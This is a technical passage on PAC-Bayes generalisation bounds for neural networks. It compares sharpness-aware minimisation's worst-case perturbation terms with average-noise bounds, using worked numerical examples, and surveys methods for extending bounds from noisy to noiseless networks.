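Möllenhoff and Khan's practical method, bSAM, learns a separate noise variance for each weight. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 80.22% accuracy, against 78.74% for SAM and 76.54% for stochastic gradient descent. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was also smaller, at 0.031 against 0.045 for SAM. But part of the gain comes from averaging, because bSAM averages the predictions of 32 networks drawn from its posterior, and they report that drawing more networks consistently improves the results.

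### Sharpness-aware posteriors

Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks*, combine a distribution over weights with a Euclidean ball. Each network v drawn from Q gets its own ball of radius ρ, and the worst-case term is the average of the maxima,

E_{v∼Q}[ max_{‖v′−v‖≤ρ} L_S(v′) ].

The worst-case loss over the KL ball is at least as large as the worst loss from shifting all of Q by one vector of length ρ, because the perturbation can differ from draw to draw. The theorem bounds E_Q[L_D] by the worst-case loss over the ball plus a term that depends on n and on the largest weight norm allowed in the parameter space. The second term is the same for every Q, so it does not shrink when the posterior is closer to the prior.

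They then minimise λ times the worst-case term plus KL(Q‖P), for a constant λ. The solution is the sharpness-aware posterior, whose density at v is proportional to the prior density times exp(−λ·max L_S), with the maximum taken over the ball around v. It has the same form as the ordinary Bayesian posterior, but a network gets a high density only if all its neighbours also fit the data. The tilted distribution Q_λ, by contrast, gives more weight to networks with a high loss.

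Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues added the idea to several Bayesian methods, including SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 82.23% to 83.57%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.011 to 0.020. On ImageNet, another network's accuracy rose from 78.59% to 78.70%. The accuracy gains are consistent but mostly small, and the paper's claim to improve every metric is too strong.

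### PAC-Bayes as a worst case over a ball

The PAC-Bayes theorem is itself a statement about a KL ball of weight distributions, with the prior at its centre. Restricted to posteriors with KL(Q‖P) ≤ R, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup_{KL(Q‖P)≤R} ( E_Q[L_D] − E_Q[L_S] ) ≤ √( (R + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The worst-case term is now the largest generalisation gap of any distribution in the KL ball, so it bounds the gap of any Q that a learner picks from the ball after seeing the data.

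The dual formula shows where the complexity term comes from. It gives the worst-case gap as the minimum over λ > 0 of λR + λ·log E_P[exp(gap/λ)]. For a fixed weight vector, the gap is an average over n independent examples, and its variance over training sets is at most 1/(4n). By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(gap/λ) over training sets is at most exp(1/(8nλ²)). If we ignore the fluctuations of E_P[exp(gap/λ)] between training sets, the worst case is at most the minimum of λR + 1/(8nλ), which is √(R/(2n)). This equals √(2R) times the largest possible standard deviation of the gap, 1/(2√n). The remaining log(n/δ) in the theorem accounts for the fluctuations and for allowing every R at once. With R = 5,000 and n = 50,000, √(R/(2n)) is already 0.2236, and the full complexity term at δ = 0.05 is 0.2239.

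Since the theorem covers all posteriors simultaneously, it also covers every distribution Q′ in a small ball around Q, as long as the complexity term uses KL(Q′‖P). For Gaussians with the same covariance σ²I, the square root of the divergence is proportional to the distance between the means, so

KL(Q′‖P) ≤ (√KL(Q‖P) + √r)².

With KL(Q‖P) = 5,000 and r = 0.1, the right side is 5,045, and the complexity term rises from 0.224 to 0.225. The bound then limits the largest population loss over these shifted Gaussians to at most their largest empirical loss plus 0.225. This guarantee is stronger than one for Q alone, and it needs the worst-case term because it covers every Gaussian in the ball.

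## What the sample size, the confidence level and the radius do

The corrected bounds in the last two sections differ in their empirical terms, but they all keep the complexity term of the PAC-Bayes theorem,

√( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The table shows how it responds to each of its three inputs.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 50,000, δ = 0.000001 | n = 500,000, δ = 0.05 |
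|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0118 | 0.0157 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 0.1007 | 0.1012 | 0.0319 |
| 5,000 | 0.2239 | 0.2242 | 0.0708 |
| 50,000 | 0.7072 | 0.7073 | 0.2236 |

### Confidence costs very little

Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds log(50,000), or 10.8 nats, to the numerator. If the divergence is 5,000 nats, the complexity term rises by 0.0002. δ matters only when Q hardly differs from P, as in the first row, where the complexity term grows by a third.

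A tiny δ protects only against an unlucky draw of the training set, and only if the examples are independent and new data come from the same distribution. It doesn't cover the error in E_Q[L_S], which we have to estimate by testing noisy copies of the network. With 10,000 copies, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012 at a failure probability of 0.05 and 0.026 at one in a million. That increase is almost 60 times the increase in the theorem's bound for the same change in δ, though more copies would shrink the margin.

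### Where the sample size enters

The sample size n has the largest effect. For a fixed divergence, the complexity term shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve it. With a divergence of 5,000 nats, reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 251,000 examples. The gain is smaller if training on more data also moves the weights further from the prior mean, and there is no gain if the divergence grows in proportion to n.

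A larger sample also increases the logarithmic term, but only slightly. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 examples adds 2.3 nats. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) replace log(n) with log ξ(n), where ξ(n) lies between √n and 2 + √(2n). For large n, this upper limit is slightly below Maurer's 2√n.

A union bound over sample sizes makes any PAC-Bayes bound hold for all n at once. If size n gets 6δ/(π²n²) of the failure probability δ, the ln(1/δ) term grows by about 22 nats at n = 50,000. One can then monitor the bound as data arrive and stop collecting when it is low enough.

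The sample size appears in a third place, the tail term 1/√n in the bounds for Euclidean balls and ellipsoids, which covers noise that falls outside the region. At 50,000 examples it is 0.0045. Its slow rate comes from a choice in the proof and is easy to avoid. Using t = log(n) instead of ½·log(n) in the chi-square bound gives a tail of 1/n, or 0.00002, and increases the radius only from σ(√k + √log(n)) to σ(√k + √(2·log(n))), which is 0.14% for a million weights. Some such term is unavoidable whenever a proof controls the loss only in a bounded region, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026), which works with first and second derivatives averaged over the noise, notes that replacing those averages by a maximum over a region would leave a residual term of this kind. The KL ball of weight distributions has no tail term, since Q always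 lies in its own ball.

The noise scale sometimes depends on n as well. An example in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* sets the posterior's noise scale to the prior's divided by √n. Each weight then adds at most ½·log(n) to the divergence. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this comes to 5.4 million nats, which gives a complexity term of about 7. This choice is convenient for proving rates in low dimensions, but for a network the two scales have to nearly match.

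### When the rate approaches 1/n

The kl form of the theorem can tighten faster than 1/√n. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive from it a bound that makes the two rates visible. With b = (KL(Q‖P) + log(ξ(n)/δ))/n,

E_Q[L_D] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + b + √(2·E_Q[L_S]·b).

For a fixed divergence, b shrinks like 1/n and the square-root term like 1/√n. The two are equal when E_Q[L_S] = b/2. When the loss is the error rate, the fast rate dominates as long as the noisy network makes fewer training errors than half the divergence in nats. At 5,000 nats the limit is about 2,500 errors, which is 5% of 50,000 examples but only 0.5% of 500,000. A network whose error rate under noise stays constant will therefore leave the fast regime as the training set grows.

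Inverting kl exactly at 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05 gives the following margins above the empirical loss.

| Empirical loss under noise | Margin, n = 50,000 | Margin, n = 500,000 | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 9.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.157 | 0.037 | 4.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.221 | 0.067 | 3.3 |
| Any (square-root form) | 0.224 | 0.071 | 3.2 |

Agreement between draws from Q can help, as a low training loss does. *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) has a fast-rate bound with a flatness term that depends on whether different draws agree on the training examples. If they always agree, the term is h² times the empirical loss, where h is a constant. When h is small, the term is small even if the shared predictions are often wrong.

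### A quadratic example

The radius affects both the empirical term and the complexity term, so we need a model of the loss. Suppose a network with k = 1,000,000 weights is trained on n = 50,000 examples, and training ends at a minimum of a smooth loss between 0 and 1. At that minimum, the Hessian H has trace 1,000 and largest eigenvalue 100, and the weights lie at distance 1 from the prior mean.

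To second order, noise N(0, σ²I) raises the loss by ½σ²·tr(H) on average, which is 0.05 at σ = 0.01. If the prior has the same noise scale, the KL divergence is 1/(2 × 0.0001) = 5,000 nats. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses the same pair of Gaussians and formula. The complexity term is 0.224, so the noisy network's population loss exceeds the unperturbed network's training loss by at most about 0.27.

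The worst-case term replaces the average over this noise with a maximum over the Euclidean ball that contains the noise with probability 1 − 1/√n. This ball has radius 0.01 × (1,000 + 3.3), or about 10. The worst-case rise in the loss is half the squared radius times the largest eigenvalue, or about 5,000. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the worst-case term is vacuous.

The next table repeats the calculation for other noise scales, using the best prior variance for each. This lowers the divergence at σ = 0.01 to 4,975 nats. The table leaves out the few dozen nats that the list of priors adds.

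| Noise scale σ | Radius ρ of the ball | Average rise | Worst-case rise (formula) | Complexity term | Average rise plus complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.13 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.013 | 1,300 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.050 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.013 | 13 | 0.085 | 8,500 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.200 | 20,000 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

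The first row corresponds to SAM's usual radius of 0.05. Its worst-case rise is a reasonable 0.125 (0.13 after rounding σ), but the noise is so small that the divergence is 3 million nats. If the prior had the same noise scale, the divergence would be 200 million nats and the complexity term about 45.

No other radius brings the worst-case bound in this example below 1. The worst-case rise stays below 1 only for radii up to 0.14, and the complexity term falls below 1 only for radii above 2.1. For the two ranges to meet, the largest eigenvalue times the squared distance from the prior mean would have to be below 0.44, and here it is 100. Foret and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of about 1.0 after training an image classifier with SAM. Even with that value, the ranges would meet only if the weights were within 0.66 of the prior mean.

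The average inequality, on the other hand, has a best noise scale. Write T for the trace and d for the distance from the prior mean, and ignore the logarithm. The total ½σ²T + d/(2σ√n) is smallest at σ³ = d/(2T√n), where it equals

(3/2)·(Td²/(4n))^(1/3).

In the example, this gives σ = 0.013 and a total of 0.257. The total shrinks only as n^(−1/3), because the best σ gets smaller as n grows, and a smaller σ raises the divergence.

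The bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues is lower when the unperturbed training loss is zero. The noisy loss is then ½σ²T and b is about d²/(2σ²n). Their product, Td²/(4n), does not depend on σ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives a bound of (2 + √2)·√(Td²/(4n)), or 0.24. This bound shrinks like 1/√n, and inverting kl exactly lowers it to about 0.205. Because the noise adds to the training loss, no network with positive curvature can reach a rate of 1/n in this model, even if it fits its training data perfectly.

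### The ratio of worst case to average

Ignoring the small correction to the radius, the noise has length σ√k. The worst-case rise at that radius is ½σ²k·λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, and dividing by the average rise gives

k·λ_max / tr(H).

In the example the ratio is 100,000. It doesn't depend on the radius, because both rises grow with the square of the radius. When no eigenvalue is negative, the ratio ranges from 1, for a loss that curves equally in all directions, to k, for a loss that curves in only one. The quantity tr(H)/λ_max works as an effective number of curved directions, here 10 out of a million. The average rise is small because almost all the noise goes into the flat directions.

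Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, give the same two expressions, ρ²λ_max/2 and ρ²·tr(H)/(2k). They conclude that the theory behind SAM supports minimising average sharpness.

At a radius of 0.05, SAM's perturbation would reach the worst-case rise of 0.125 only if it pointed along the steepest eigenvector. Luo and colleagues found that the two are often poorly aligned in practice. If only a tenth of the perturbation's squared length lay in that direction and the rest in flat ones, the rise would be 0.0125.

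A KL budget on weight distributions behaves very differently from a Euclidean radius. When σ = 0.01, the budget is r = 0.1 nats, and all the curvature lies in ten directions with eigenvalue 100, the mean of the Gaussian can move by up to σ√(2r), or about 0.0045. Moving it that far in a direction of highest curvature raises the expected loss by λ_max·σ²r, from 0.050 to 0.051. If distributions of any shape are allowed, the worst expected loss in the ball is 0.061.

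### Choosing the radius after seeing the data

The radius SAM uses in training and the radius in the bound need different treatment. The training radius is part of the procedure that produces the weights, and the theorem covers every posterior, so one can tune it freely. For example, one can train with ρ = 0.05 and then evaluate the bound with σ = 0.01.

The training radius still affects the bound because it changes the trained weights. In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) varied SAM's radius on an image classification dataset. As the radius rose from 0.001 to 0.05, the trace of the Hessian fell from 4,920 to 3,028, while test accuracy peaked at 76.6% at a radius of 0.02 and dropped to 73.8% at 0.05. At σ = 0.01, the fall in the trace would lower the average rise in loss from the Gaussian noise from 0.25 to 0.15. The bound could therefore be lower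 at a radius of 0.05 than at 0.02, where accuracy was highest.

In the average inequality, the noise scale can be chosen freely as long as the list of prior variances starts from a constant c that does not depend on it. The priors in the SAM and Fisher SAM proofs depend on the radius, so in those proofs the radius must come from a list fixed in advance. A list of m candidates adds log(m) nats to the numerator.

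Choosing the radius from a list loosens the bound very little. Radii from 0.001 to 1,000 in steps of 1% give about 1,390 candidates, and allowing for all of them adds 7.2 nats to the divergence. At a divergence of 5,000, this raises the complexity term by 0.00016. Rounding the best radius to the nearest candidate raises the bound by less than 0.001.

Choosing the radius on a validation set does not remove the need for this correction if the bound uses that radius. Foret and colleagues chose SAM's radius by training networks on 90% of the training images and comparing them on the other 10%. The chosen radius therefore depends on all the training images, not only the held-out 10%.

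Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe two published bounds that omitted such a correction: they optimised the parameter λ of the linear PAC-Bayes bound after seeing the data, without a union bound. For losses with a limited range, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' own bound holds for all λ at once and adds only log ξ(n). For unbounded losses with sufficiently light tails, they divide the possible values of KL(Q‖P) into n intervals, which adds 1 + log(n) nats, or 11.8 for 50,000 examples.

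### The Hessian trace in place of the worst case

Since the average rise is ½σ²·tr(H), a bound can contain the trace directly, without a maximum. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) divides most flatness-based bounds into this PAC-Bayes family and one based on which minima gradient descent with large steps can settle in.

Wang, Keskar and colleagues published an early version in *Identifying Generalization Properties in Neural Networks* (2018). It gives each weight its own noise, smaller where the diagonal entry of the Hessian is larger. The prior spreads each weight over a fixed range ±τ_i, so a weight with noise range ±σ_i adds log(τ_i/σ_i) nats. Their final bound contains √(d/n), where d is the number of weights, and this term is already 4.5 for the example. In their experiments they treat the parameter corresponding to λ as an ordinary hyperparameter, and they acknowledge that a valid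 choice would need a grid and a union bound.

Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, start from the linear bound and minimise it over Gaussian posteriors. For a prior N(0, σ₀²I), the result is the training loss at the trained weights θ plus

‖θ‖²/(2λσ₀²) + ½σ₀²·tr(H),

up to a constant and an error of order σ₀⁴. Their loss measures performance under adversarial attacks on the input, but this step does not depend on that. Computing the trace for a whole network was too expensive, so they penalise only the trace for the top layer, which has a closed formula.

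Zhang and colleagues obtain a bound on the gap that looks tighter. It is about √(Cαr²/n) when the loss is at most C, the weights lie within distance r of the prior mean, and the trace is at most α. In the example, it is 0.14, against 0.24 above. The improvement comes from subtracting the curvature of the population loss from that of the training loss. Noise raises both losses by nearly the same amount, so most of the average rise cancels.

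The result has two weaknesses. First, the theorem defines α as the largest trace for any weights in the allowed region and any single example, including unseen ones. The bound therefore still depends on a worst case, now over a much larger region than SAM's ball. Zhang and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous based on traces measured at networks they trained, which can be far below α. Second, the best noise scale in their proof is large. With a factor of 1.1 in front of the training loss, the noise scale in the example is about 0.033 and the average rise in loss would be 0.55, which is too close to the maximum loss of 1 for a quadratic approximation.

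Using different noise for each layer can help more than improving the proof. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) chooses a separate noise covariance for each layer from its curvature and the distance its weights moved. With one noise scale per layer, d√T becomes the sum of d_i√T_i over layers, which is never larger. Suppose one layer accounts for 99% of the squared distance and 1% of the trace, and another accounts for the rest. The sum is then 6.3 instead of 31.6, and the total of 0.24 in the example falls to about 0.05. A grid for the prior variances at 7 nats per layer would add only 350 nats for 50 layers. Layers in real networks may differ less than this, but a single noise scale cannot exploit any difference between them.

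### What depends on the quadratic approximation

The average rise of 0.05, the ratio of 100,000, the best noise scale and the rates derived from that scale depend on the shape of the loss, but the table of complexity terms, the penalty for tuning and the distance a KL budget allows do not.

Experiments give some support for approximating the average rise in loss by ½σ²·tr(H). Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, added Gaussian noise to the final weights and averaged the change in loss over 100 draws, which differed from the approximation by less than 3%. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the trace was 4,128 after ordinary training, 2,429 after SAM and 1,728 after their own method, which uses pairs of opposite noise vectors. At σ = 0.01 the approximation gives rises of 0.21, 0.12 and 0.09, so the trace of 1,000 in the example is somewhat optimistic.

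General guarantees for the approximation are much weaker than these measurements. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is at most M/6 times the average cubed length of the noise. At σ = 0.01 the length is 10, so the error bound is 167M, and keeping it below 0.05 requires M < 0.0003. The tutorial's example avoids the Hessian by assuming that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, which gives a rise of at most Lσ√k. To guarantee a rise of at most 0.05, L would have to be 0.005, and the Hessian could not have an eigenvalue of 100 over any appreciable distance.

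The failure of the worst-case term depends less on the approximation, even though the formula is meaningless at a radius of 10 and Wen and colleagues prove their results only for radii close to zero. To come close to 1, the loss only has to follow the quadratic along the steepest direction to a distance of about 0.14, and every larger ball contains that point.

The Hessian is no use for the 0–1 loss, because the error rate is constant except where a prediction flips. Its second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though noise increases the number of errors. Testing noisy copies of the network still gives the average error rate under noise, so the bound does not need the quadratic approximation.

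## From the perturbed predictor to the network that is used

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the population loss of a network with noisy weights, but people normally use the trained network without noise. The SAM proof connects the two by assuming that noise does not lower the population loss, and later proofs often make the same assumption. Luo and colleagues use it for their version of the bound, and *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) requires it for every network in a sequence trained on successively shifted data.

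### When the assumption holds and when it fails

For small noise, whether the assumption holds depends on curvature, because noise changes L_D on average by about ½σ² times the trace of its Hessian. At a minimum of the population loss, this trace cannot be negative. At the global minimum, the assumption holds for noise of any size, because no weights have a lower loss. But training minimises the empirical loss, so the trained weights are near a minimum of the population loss only if the two losses have a similar shape there, which is close to what a generalisation bound is meant to establish.

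The assumption also holds at every setting of the weights for a network without nonlinear units and a loss that is convex in the outputs, such as cross-entropy. Each output is a sum of products of weights from different layers, so independent zero-mean noise leaves the average output unchanged. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss under noise is therefore at least the loss without noise. This argument fails for ReLU networks because noise switches units on and off, which shifts the average output.

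The assumption that noise does not lower the population loss can fail even with a single weight. Let L_D(w) = 0.3 + 0.1·cos(10w). Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the cosine by exp(−50σ²), which is 0.135 at σ = 0.2. At w = 0, noise then lowers the loss from 0.4 to 0.314. The assumption fails wherever the cosine is positive, which is half of all values of w. It holds at the minimum w = π/10, where noise raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.286.

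How much a failure of the assumption matters depends on σ. At the noise scale corresponding to SAM's default radius, about 0.0000083 for the network with 36.5 million weights, even a trace of −1,000 would lower the population loss by only 0.00000003. At σ = 0.01 the same trace would lower it by 0.05. The assumption is therefore almost harmless where the complexity term is far too large anyway, but it matters at noise scales where the bound could be informative.

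Training data show how noise changes the empirical loss, but not how it changes the population loss. Suppose there are a billion equally likely images and the right answer is always "yes". A model has one weight w. If w has finitely many decimal places, its digits encode a list of image numbers, and the model answers "yes" only for the images on the list. For every other w it always answers "yes". After seeing 50,000 images, a learner picks a tiny w whose digits list exactly those images. The empirical error is zero, and it stays zero under Gaussian noise because the noisy w almost surely has infinitely many decimals. With a prior centred on zero and σ = 0.1, KL(Q‖P) is practically zero and the PAC-Bayes bound is about 0.012. The bound is correct for the noisy model, which never errs, but the noiseless model is wrong on 99.995% of new images.

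A held-out set could test the assumption, but it would also make the assumption unnecessary, because one could then apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the noiseless network.

### The maximum makes the assumption unnecessary

The example does not contradict the SAM theorem, whose worst-case term is 1 here because the ball around w contains other short decimals that list other images. A bound with a maximum over a Euclidean ball can hold without the assumption.

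Suppose all the weights that training could produce lie within distance R of zero. Before seeing the data, cover this region with balls of radius ρ/2, and in each ball pick the weight vector with the highest population loss (or one as close to it as we like). These vectors do not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to them. After training, w lies in one of the balls, and the vector picked for that ball is at most ρ away from w. Its population loss is at least L_D(w), and its empirical loss is at most the maximum over the ball around w. At most (1 + 4R/ρ)^k balls are needed, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

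L_D(w) ≤ max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L_S(w + ε) + √( (k·log(1 + 4R/ρ) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This complexity term also grows with the number of weights, so the bound is no more useful than SAM's for large networks. But if R is at most ρ/2, one ball is enough and the term shrinks to √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.0055 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. For the network with 36.5 million weights, the SAM theorem is nontrivial only when ‖w‖ is below 0.074ρ, well below ρ/2. In that range, applying Hoeffding's inequality once gives a better bound without any assumption about noise.

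The average inequality avoids the looseness of the maximum, but it has no such shortcut, so applying it to the noiseless network requires one of the methods below.

### Keeping the noise

The simplest option is to deploy the noisy predictor itself, which the theorem covers directly. The noise raises the loss, by 0.085 in the quadratic example at the noise scale that gives the lowest bound. The predictor can also give different answers to the same input, and Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, consider random predictions unusable in many practical situations.

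A vote among many noisy copies removes most of the randomness. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the noisy networks are wrong on it, so the vote's error rate is at most twice their average error rate. For a linear classifier with two classes, the vote always agrees with the noiseless classifier because the noise is symmetric, so the same bound holds for the noiseless classifier. For a deep network, the two can disagree. Leblanc and Germain derive bounds for votes that are up to twice as tight as those of popular alternatives, though accuracy is sometimes lower.

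### The margin argument

Small changes in a network's outputs do not matter if its predictions are clear-cut. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the empirical margin loss L_{S,γ}(w) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, require that, with probability at least ½ over the noise, no output changes by γ/4 or more on any possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the error rate of the noiseless network satisfies

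L_D(w) ≤ L_{S,γ}(w) + 4·√( (KL(Q‖P) + log(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The proof keeps only the noise draws that meet the requirement, and under these every margin moves by less than γ/2. So if the noiseless network errs on a new example, the noisy network's margin there is at most γ/2. Likewise, if the noisy network's margin on a training example is at most γ/2, the noiseless network's margin there is at most γ. The PAC-Bayes theorem connects these two statements by bounding the noisy network's margin loss at γ/2 on new examples in terms of the same loss on the training set.

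Discarding up to half the draws can increase the divergence from KL(Q‖P) to at most 2(KL(Q‖P) + 1). The rest of the factor 4 comes from a loose version of the PAC-Bayes theorem. With KL(Q‖P) = 5,000 nats, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the printed complexity term is 1.27. The same argument with the sharper theorem used in the earlier sections gives 0.32, compared with 0.22 for the noisy predictor.

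What remains is to find a σ that meets the requirement, and this is where spectral norms come in. The spectral norm ‖W_i‖ of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A perturbation U_i in one layer changes that layer's output, and each later layer can stretch the change by at most its own spectral norm. ReLUs never enlarge a difference. For a network with d layers, inputs of length at most B and perturbations with ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/d, the output therefore changes by at most

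e·B·(∏‖W_i‖)·Σ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖.

If each layer has at most h units, the Gaussian noise matrices all have spectral norms below σ√(2h·log(4dh)) with probability at least ½. Neyshabur and colleagues rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β, which leaves a ReLU network's predictions unchanged, and arrive at

σ = γ / (42·d·B·β^(d−1)·√(h·log(4dh))).

Since β depends on the training data, they replace it here by the nearest value on a grid fixed in advance.

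This σ is tiny. For example, a network with five layers of 1,000 units and random weights of variance 1/1,000 has a spectral norm of about 2 in each layer and ‖w‖² of about 5,000, so no output can exceed 32 for an input of length 1. Even with a margin of 32, σ is about 0.0001, KL(Q‖P) is 270 billion nats, and the printed complexity term for 50,000 examples is about 9,300. Counting the five million weights at 8 bits each would give a term of 17. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that their bound improves on counting weights only if the weight matrices have structure such as low rank, and that the numerical bounds of Dziugaite and Roy are much tighter.

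Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, attribute the looseness partly to noise that is equal in all directions. They choose each layer's noise covariance to minimise KL(Q‖P) while keeping the change in the outputs within the margin. Their bounds are comparable to or tighter than earlier ones of this type.

### Noise resilience on unseen inputs

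The margin argument requires each accepted noise draw to be harmless for every input. Requiring only that most draws be harmless for each input separately would be much easier, but a network's tolerance to noise varies with the input, and we can measure it only on the training examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, prove that the tolerance to noise carries over to new inputs. They remark that assuming it on test data would be "cheating", which also describes the SAM assumption. Their method uses an ordered list of R conditions on the network's internal behavior for a given input, for example that the norm of a hidden layer's output is not too large. If the earlier conditions hold for an input, noise must rarely change the quantities in the next condition by much.

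Suppose all the conditions hold with some slack on every training example. The first condition is robust to noise on any input, so a PAC-Bayes argument shows that it also holds on most new inputs. On those inputs the second condition is robust to noise, so the same argument shows that it holds on most new inputs too, and so on for the remaining conditions. Each step adds a complexity term, so the final bound on the noiseless network's error is L_{S,γ}(w) plus roughly R times the usual term. For ReLU networks, R is proportional to the depth.

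The bound requires every hidden unit's input to be far enough from zero, on every training example, that noise cannot switch the unit on or off. Real networks violate this condition. In practice a few units always have inputs close to zero, and the bound grows as the smallest of these inputs approaches zero. Nagarajan and Kolter tested networks with 40 units per layer on handwritten digits. Their bound grew with the depth D like 1.57^D, while bounds based on products of spectral norms grew like 2.15^D. Their bound was still orders of magnitude larger at moderate depths and became the smaller one only at 28 layers.

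There may also be a more basic obstacle. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), by the same two researchers, constructs linear classifiers and neural networks that have test error below a small ε when trained by gradient descent. For these examples, any two-sided bound that holds for all the classifiers gradient descent might output is larger than 1 − ε.

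### Smooth outputs and ReLU networks

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, also treat each input separately, but obtain the tolerance from smoothness. They assume that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights has length at most G for all inputs and weights, and that the second derivatives are bounded too. To first order, noise then shifts the output on any one input with a standard deviation of at most σG, and large shifts are exponentially rare. For a margin γ above some minimum, this gives

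L_D(w) ≤ a·L_{S,γ}(w) + b·(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/n + c·exp(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ)).

The printed theorem divides the divergence by 2n instead of n, apparently because the paper's Gaussian formula for KL(Q‖P) omits the factor ½. With the constants from the paper's experiments, a is 2.6, b is 1.1 and c is 14. The exponential term does not shrink with more data, and keeping it below 0.01 requires a margin of at least about 4σG.

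ReLU networks are not smooth in this sense, but for a fixed input the active units form a linear network, which is smooth. Noise can change which units are active, and Banerjee and colleagues allow for this with an extra margin. For networks with more than two layers, they replace γ in the margin loss with γ + 2ϱ, where ϱ is at least G‖w‖.

This extra margin makes the bound vacuous. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with d layers and no bias terms by a factor λ multiplies its output by λ^d. By Euler's identity, the output therefore equals 1/d times the inner product of the weights with the gradient, so it is at most G‖w‖/d. No training example can have a margin as large as ϱ, so the margin loss at γ + 2ϱ is 1. Scaling up the weights, as Banerjee and colleagues suggest, does not make up for the extra margin, because G‖w‖ grows by the same factor λ^d as the output. The same holds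 for two layers, where ϱ is 1.5·G‖w‖.

The bound plotted in the experiments leaves out the extra margin and the exponential term, so its values are not guarantees for the networks. The quantities in it still follow the test error, since the plotted bound rises with more randomised labels and falls with more training examples.

### Pricing the step with the Jensen gap

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère avoid margins altogether in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*. They start from an identity. Let Ω be the amount by which noise raises the empirical loss minus the amount by which it raises the population loss,

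Ω = (E_Q[L_S] − L_S(w)) − (E_Q[L_D] − L_D(w)).

Adding and subtracting terms in the PAC-Bayes theorem gives

L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + Ω + complexity term,

so Ω is the exact price of removing the noise. In the example with the list of images, it is almost 1. The SAM assumption says that the second bracket is not negative, which leaves at most the rise in the empirical loss.

The difference between the loss at the mean weights and the average loss under noise is called the Jensen gap. Ω is the generalisation gap of this difference, so standard tools can bound it. Lemire Paquin and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs on the training examples. For a loss with values between 0 and 1 and the posterior N(w, σ²I), their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, all w with ‖w‖ ≤ R satisfy

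L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + 2c·(Rσ/√n)·√(β²J + ℓ²H) + 8σ²B·√(2·log(8/δ)/n) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

Here ℓ bounds the slope of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, β bounds how fast that slope changes, and c can be √π. J measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and H measures how strongly that response varies. The Jensen gap must be at most σ²B for every input and every allowed w.

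The empirical term is the training loss without noise. If σ and the divergence stay fixed, every other term shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the total in the quadratic example shrank only like n^(−1/3). For a linear classifier with ten classes, inputs of length at most 1, β = 1, R = ‖w‖ = 10 and σ = 0.1, the linear-model version of the theorem gives a complexity term of 0.22 for 50,000 examples, and removing the noise adds 0.13.

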